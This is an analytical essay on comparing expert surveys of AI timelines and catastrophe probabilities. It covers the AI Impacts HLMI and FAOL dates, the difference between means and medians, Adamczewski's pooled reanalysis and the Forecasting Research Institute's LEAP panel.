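Reports sometimes pair one survey's results with another survey's definition. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* correctly describes HLMI in the 2023 survey as machines outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter pairs the 2023 results with Müller and Bostrom's wording about most human professions. The summary also describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The report does warn that estimates "differ enormously by definition".

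### The 18% and the 5%

The surveys' estimates of catastrophe are also hard to compare because they are averaged differently. Müller and Bostrom reported a mean probability of 18% that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 2016 survey reported a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become less worried, because one set of answers could produce both. For example, answers of 1%, 5% and 48% have a mean of 18% and a median of 5%.

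Müller and Bostrom switched to means for this question and did not report medians, so only the means can be compared. AI Impacts later gave the 2016 mean as 9%, half the earlier figure.

Even that drop may come from the choice of respondents. In 2012–13 the mean was 24% among the AGI researchers and 18% at the philosophy and theory conference, but 6% in the Greek association and 8% among the most-cited authors. The last two groups, which Müller and Bostrom call the technical ones, had 55 respondents in total and a combined mean of about 7%, slightly lower than the 9% in 2016. So there is no sign that technical researchers became less worried.

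| Survey | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Not reported | 18% |
| 2016 | 5% | 9% |
| 2019 | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% |

The median can also hide changes that the mean shows. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the middle answer can stay at 5% while many other answers change. Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

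## Which comparisons between surveys hold up?

Comparisons over time are safest when researchers ask similar people the same question and calculate the forecast dates in the same way. The three published AI Impacts surveys come closest to this. Their definitions of HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) have stayed the same since 2016, so changes in the dates can't come from changes in the definitions.

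### One question, asked three times

In their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues give 50% dates for HLMI of 2061, 2060 and 2047 in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For FAOL they give 2136, 2164 and 2116. (Counting 122 years from 2016, as the original paper reported, gives 2138 instead of 2136.)

Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either shift. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers from each group before comparing averages, so a few answers like "a million years" can't decide the result. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI (*p* = 0.0001) and once in 200 for FAOL (*p* = 0.0052). The tests cover only respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format, but the fixed-years group provides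 a rough check. Its dates always come out later, yet in 2023 it put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years that both formats together gave in 2022.

The sample also grew from two publication venues to six, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two original conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. This suggests that the date didn't move just because researchers from the added venues expected faster progress.

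Response rates were low in both years, at 17% and 15%, which could bias either date. AI Impacts found that in 2023, people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. This group also expected HLMI earlier, so 2047 is probably a little late as an estimate for everyone AI Impacts contacted. A bias like this affects a comparison between years less than it affects either date, provided it stays about the same size.

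The change from 2016 to 2022 is much harder to interpret, because the answers to two questions that should nearly agree moved in opposite directions. The HLMI date, which comes from asking about tasks, moved one year closer, which alone would suggest stable opinion. The FAOL date, which comes from asking about occupations, moved 28 years further away, which alone would suggest growing skepticism. The FAOL shift may be mostly noise, since few people answered and the dates depend heavily on the fitted curves.

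After the 2016 survey, forecast dates moved later for 15 of its 18 specific tasks and earlier for only three, even though the date for HLMI itself moved earlier. Part of this shift was unavoidable, because AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could arguably already do, and respondents can't forecast a date before the day they answer. A task that people in 2016 expected AI to do by 2021 could therefore only move later.

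The simple medians give a clearer picture of the whole period because they don't depend on fitted curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, gives the simple medians for 2023, which can be compared with those for 2016.

| Question | 2016 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 90 | 70 |
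| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

All four answers shifted toward earlier arrival. The fixed-probabilities medians for HLMI and FAOL both moved 13 years earlier, from 2056 to 2043 and from 2106 to 2093. The fixed-years answers would have risen a little even if nobody had changed their mind, because 40 years from 2023 is seven years later than 40 years from 2016. That difference probably doesn't fully explain a rise from 30% to 50%.

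### No published answers since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The newest published answers in the series therefore date from October 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then. For example, an AI system first reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad nine months after those answers were collected.

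We can't use experts' errors about the next 18 months to work out how many years to take off the 2047 forecast for HLMI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted 2025 about equally well.

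### Merging tasks and occupations

Adamczewski's main proposal is to combine the HLMI and FAOL forecasts rather than choose between their dates. Adamczewski treats the two as different wordings of one question and pools the 2023 answers, giving each wording equal weight. The combined 50% date is 2073.

| 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
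| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The combined 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. Pooling can't cause this, since the date for a mixture of two groups should fall between the dates for each. The combined date is earlier because Adamczewski takes the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year, whereas AI Impacts takes the mean. A sizable minority with probabilities near zero keeps the mean well below 100% but may have little effect on the median. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. The reanalysis also replaced the gamma curves, which often miss one of a respondent's three points, with curves that pass through all of them. This barely moved the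 group's dates, which suggests that the gamma curves didn't distort the older results much.

The most useful part of the reanalysis may be the spread of individual views. The middle half of respondents gave automation a 1% to 60% chance of happening by 2048, and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. Charts in the AI Impacts papers show a much narrower band. That band represents uncertainty about the group's average, so it shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree. According to Adamczewski, a band covering 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the entire chart.

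Adamczewski argues for merging the HLMI and FAOL questions because most readers will remember a single number anyway, and separate results let them pick the one they prefer. In a check of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. So when the dates are published separately, the later one, for FAOL, is usually left out. Adamczewski adds that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who rejects merging on principle should also reject its HLMI date of 2047.

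This last argument is weaker than it looks. The two formats describe the same event by definition, but it is doubtful that respondents saw "every task" and "all occupations" as the same event. The HLMI and FAOL questions also came with different instructions and lead-ins. If people had two events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. The date also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so pooling the answers without weighting them would have given an earlier date. Opinion about FAOL is also polarized. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so a probability in the middle describes the views of few respondents.

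Merging makes comparisons over time harder. Adamczewski reanalyzed only the 2023 survey, so 2073 has no counterpart for 2016 or 2022. If it were listed after those surveys' dates of 2061 and 2060, researchers would seem to have become more cautious, when the dates for both questions had in fact moved earlier. Grilo (2025) has already treated the new number as news about expert opinion, under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, although it comes from the same answers that produced 2047. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future surveys. If its next headline date is a merged one, the earlier surveys will need the same reanalysis before anyone can see a trend.

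### Describing 2030 instead of defining HLMI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to avoid the problem of a one-line definition with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters, and the general public. Since many of the same people answer each time, the institute can see whether individuals have changed their minds, which AI Impacts can't do with a new sample every year.

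One early LEAP question described AI at the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some modern homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The instructions specify several points that HLMI definitions often leave open. Capabilities count even if nobody adopts them, the computing must cost no more than a human professional's salary for the same time, and the system must usually be about as reliable as the people who do the work.

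Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality, rather than giving each scenario a probability. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress.

The institute at first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning. Suppose one panelist is sure that 2030 will be a borderline case and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of breakthroughs so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both could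 answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already comes close to AGI and that there is no option for less progress. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Murphy added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened by 2025.

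Murphy answered that people disagree about what AI can do now, so they will always disagree about how much progress a scenario represents. Murphy regards the range of views in a survey as "a feature, not a bug." This is only partly convincing, because the spread of answers is informative when panelists disagree about the future but is measurement error when they disagree about what the scenario means. In the second case, two people who expect exactly the same future will give different answers. Another reader suggested asking separately what AI can already do, which would help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. The panel could answer that question in every wave.

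LEAP's repeated questions are a better basis for comparison. In the eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both the first and eighth waves. Over nine months, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The changes are modest, but they can't be explained by a new definition or a new sample.

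### Reading a new date

LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI also comes from the eighth wave. Even a shared label wouldn't be enough to make it comparable with 2047. For example, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI", but defines it as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work.

- What exactly has to happen? LEAP's AGI needs to do only non-physical work and may cost more than a person, but it must be commercially available and reach the required standard in every primarily non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, based on beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.
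- Who decides that it has happened? More than half of the LEAP panelists must agree that AGI exists. A forecast therefore also depends on how readily the panelists expect each other to agree.
- Does the date assume that the event will happen at all? The 2050 date does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognize AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. An overall 50% chance requires 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the conditional forecast. Experts put 50% of that forecast by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from different answers.
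- Who answered, and in what format? LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, while AI Impacts surveys authors at AI venues. LEAP asked for a probability and then a conditional year, which matches neither of the AI Impacts formats.
- How wide is the forecast? Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. That range is twice as long as the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.
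- Which earlier figure used the same question? The 2047 date did not. It covers physical tasks, requires machines to be cheaper than people, and doesn't assume that HLMI will arrive by 2100. The best comparison for LEAP's 2050 will be the same panel's answer to the same question in a later wave.
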